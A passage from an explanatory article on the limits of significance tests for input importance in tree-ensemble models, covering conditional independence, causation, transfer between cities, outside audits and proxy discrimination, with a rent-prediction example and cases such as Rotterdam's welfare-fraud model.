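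Their bound implies that, with 100 independent yes/no inputs and up to about 7 million cases, the expected error of a single tree is at least half the variance of the product. For a forest and an outcome without noise, the corresponding number is about 1,300 cases. An exhaustive search over all trees would need far fewer cases, but it takes too much computation. The bound is almost uninformative for tables with only a few inputs, and the proof doesn't cover boosting. The problem is also easier if X₁ has an effect α of its own, because the algorithm can then find X₁ first. The number of cases this takes is roughly proportional to 1/α².

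One-split trees aren't a safe default even when the inputs don't interact. *Comment* (2008), a response to a review of boosting, reports a simulation with an additive class boundary in which boosted one-split trees overfitted more and misclassified more cases than larger trees.

The agency can check its learner by adding an artificial interaction of known size to the rents, retraining both ensembles and recording how often the test detects the interaction. If the test misses interactions that would matter in practice, a large p-value for a real input is no evidence that the input lacks such an interaction.

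### Why every test of conditional independence needs assumptions

Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence works for all data when the other inputs are continuous. A test that is valid at the 5% level for every distribution has no more power than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that distance to the station really affects rents and that a test detects this in 60% of datasets. Someone then replaces the digits of each flat's floor area, from the tenth decimal place onwards, with a coded version of its distance. Anyone who knows the code can read the distance from the floor area, so the distance column adds nothing and the null hypothesis is true. But there are countless possible codes, and to someone who doesn't know which one was used, the digits look random and the table looks like the original. Averaged over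 all codes, the test must therefore still reject about 60% of the time, so for at least one code its Type I error is about 60% or more. By the same reasoning, a test that keeps this error at 5% for every code can't detect the real effect in more than about 5% of the original datasets.

The averaging is essential because a test could look for one particular code, but not for all of them at once. Shah and Peters also show that some alternatives are clearly different from every individual distribution under the null hypothesis.

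Testing can still be useful despite the theorem, but the analyst has to rule out some possibilities in advance, such as the implausible one that floor areas contain coded distances. Different tests do this in different ways.

| What the analyst assumes | Test that becomes possible | How it could fail for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The other inputs take only a few values | Ordinary independence test within each group | Too few flats in some groups |
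| The distribution of the input given the others is known | Holdout randomization test | The agency has to estimate it |
| The two regressions are accurate enough | Covariance of the residuals | Both models miss the same local pattern |
| Similar flats have similar distributions | Shuffling among similar flats | Rents jump at a district boundary |

The last row describes the smoothness assumption discussed in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026). *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) uses a different restriction, that a relation runs in only one direction.

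In practice, patterns more ordinary than coded decimals cause false findings. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) traces them to subtle effects of the other inputs, which the analyst's models miss. Suppose rents and distances vary from street to street in the same way, and both of the agency's regressions miss this pattern. If it explains 9% of the variance in each set of residuals, the residuals have a correlation of 0.09 even though distance is irrelevant. With 1,000 test flats, a 5% test of the residuals' covariance then rejects about 82% of the time.

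The theorem doesn't apply to the masking test of Giesecke and colleagues, because their null hypothesis concerns one fitted model and not the population's conditional distributions.

### "The input causes the outcome"

All the tests so far concern prediction, and an input can predict rents without affecting them. Suppose half of the flats are in renovated buildings, which raises the rent by 100 euros, but the agency has no column for renovation. Of the renovated flats, 80% have a balcony, compared with 20% of the others. A balcony itself does not affect the rent, but flats with one cost 60 euros more on average because they are more often renovated. If other chance variation has a standard deviation of 100 euros, a LOCO test needs only about 320 test flats for 80% power. A significant result would be correct, since the balcony column does improve prediction, but it would not show that adding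 a balcony raises the rent.

Causation can also run the other way. Landlords often set the deposit as a multiple of the rent, so the deposit predicts rent almost perfectly, but raising the deposit wouldn't make the flat worth more. And a real cause can add nothing to the prediction. If distance affects rents only through the travel time to the centre, and the table contains the travel time, distance should not be significant in a test.

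Fisher and colleagues give conditions under which reliance does have a causal meaning. For a yes/no input T, such as a balcony, they assume that flats with the same values of the other inputs are comparable whether or not they have a balcony (conditional ignorability). They also assume that every combination of the other inputs occurs both with and without one (positivity). If the effect is the same τ euros for every flat and the remaining noise has variance σ², their formula for the best predictor under squared loss reduces to

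MR = 1 + 2 × Var(T) × τ² / σ².

The full formula adds a term for variation in the effect, so reliance can be above 1 even if the average effect is zero. The renovation example violates the first assumption, and no test on the agency's table could detect this, because the table doesn't record renovations. The agency would need to record them, or compare rents before and after owners add balconies for reasons unrelated to the flats' quality.

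### "The result holds elsewhere"

In the formula, reliance also depends on how common balconies are, so a result may not carry over to another city. Suppose a balcony really adds 50 euros in both cities, the noise has a standard deviation of 100 euros, and balconies are independent of the other inputs. Half of the flats in the first city have a balcony, compared with only 5% in the second.

| | First city | Second city |
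|---|---|---|
| Share of flats with a balcony | 50% | 5% |
| Causal effect | 50 euros | 50 euros |
| Model reliance of the best predictor | 1.125 | 1.024 |
| Power of a LOCO test with 1,000 test flats | 99% | 51% |

An analyst might find the balcony significant in one city but not in the other and conclude that tenants have different tastes, even though the balcony has the same effect in both. Williamson and colleagues define importance for one data-generating distribution, so a change in the mix of flats can change the true importance, not just the estimate.

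The relation between the inputs and rents may differ between cities too. If the agency has labelled data from both cities, it can check for this with the invariant prediction method that Shah and Peters describe. The method tests whether rent is independent of the city once the inputs are known, so the agency could add a column for the city and test it like any other input. If the column is significant, flats with the same recorded features have different rents in the two cities, and the agency shouldn't pool them without further thought. If it isn't, the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. Before relying on an old result in a new city, the agency should repeat the test on recent flats from there.

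### What an outside auditor can test

An auditor of somebody else's model often can't choose the best test, because the model's owner decides what to disclose. The next table shows what different kinds of access allow.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing an input changes the predictions | Whether the input makes them more accurate |
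| Queries and unseen cases with known outcomes | Whether masking or resampling the input makes the predictions worse | Whether a retrained model would need the input |
| Training data, code and the right to retrain | Whether new models predict worse without the input | Whether the deployed model uses it |
| The model file | Which inputs the trees split on | Whether those splits help, unless the auditor also has outcomes |

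An auditor who can only query a deterministic model can prove that it uses an input by finding one prediction that changes when only that input is changed. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the model ignores the input, because a tree may, for example, use distance only for small flats. If changing the distance alters none of 1,000 randomly chosen predictions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same change would affect fewer than 0.3% of flats in the population sampled. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, since the answers come from the actual system.

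An auditor who has the outcomes can run the masking and holdout tests. The auditor also needs to know which cases the owner used for training in order to exclude them.

Some auditors have data but no access to the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit that built a replica of the family allowance fund's fraud detection model in 2023. A replica is at best another member of the Rashomon set, so an input that is significant in the replica may play no part in the original.

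Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of XGBoost models, measuring differences in predictions between racial groups. In data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, the model predicted reoffending 7 percentage points more often for Black people. More than 10% of audit samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a difference in the opposite direction. Leaving one important input out of the data used to query the model could also mislead the auditor.

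### "The model doesn't use the protected attribute"

Removing a protected attribute from the table doesn't stop a model from treating groups differently. Suppose the letting agency predicts whether applicants will pay on time and excludes citizenship from the inputs. Applicants from the north of the city pay on time with probability 85% and those from the south with probability 75%, regardless of citizenship. Ninety percent of the citizens live in the north, compared with 10% of the non-citizens. If the agency accepts everyone whose predicted probability is at least 80%, it accepts 90% of citizens and 10% of non-citizens.

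No test of the citizenship column reveals this. The model has no such column, so masking it changes nothing. An auditor allowed to retrain the model could fit one version with citizenship and another without it, but citizenship adds no information about payment beyond what the neighbourhood already provides. The null hypothesis is therefore true, and a valid test would reject it at most 5% of the time.

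The auditor has to compare the model's decisions between the groups, which requires getting each applicant's citizenship from another source. Zaccour and colleagues cite evidence that guessing group membership from other data makes such comparisons unreliable. The auditor can then test whether neighbourhood is the proxy by setting it to one value for everybody and seeing whether the gap disappears, as it does here. In a model with hundreds of inputs, several may jointly stand in for citizenship, so the auditor should mask them all at once. The auditor can measure how much information the inputs contain about citizenship by training a separate ensemble to predict it from them.

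Comparing only applicants who have the same values for other inputs can hide the problem again. Among applicants from the same neighbourhood, the agency treats citizens and non-citizens alike. Fisher and colleagues warn that these comparisons become superficial when they adjust for too many inputs, especially proxies. They also note that an input may be both a reasonable predictor and a proxy. Prior convictions for minor offences may help predict reoffending, but also reflect differences in how often the police arrest people of different races. A significance test can't show which inputs are legitimate.

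Rotterdam used a boosted ensemble with this problem to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. According to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, the model passed 315 inputs through 500 trees, and it appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among the inputs. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023) and *WIRED* obtained the code, training data and model file through freedom of information laws, so they could examine the model's internals. The city had suspended the system in 2021.

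In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office acted against the student lender Earnest over a possible proxy, alleging that its underwriting algorithm used a "Cohort Default Rate" and that this led to disparate outcomes. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the variable as an average rate of loan defaults associated with specific higher education institutions. Earnest settled for 2.5 million dollars and agreed to stop using the variable. A significance test could have shown whether the default rate improved Earnest's predictions, but the allegation concerned its effect on different groups of applicants, and an input can both improve predictions and produce disparities.
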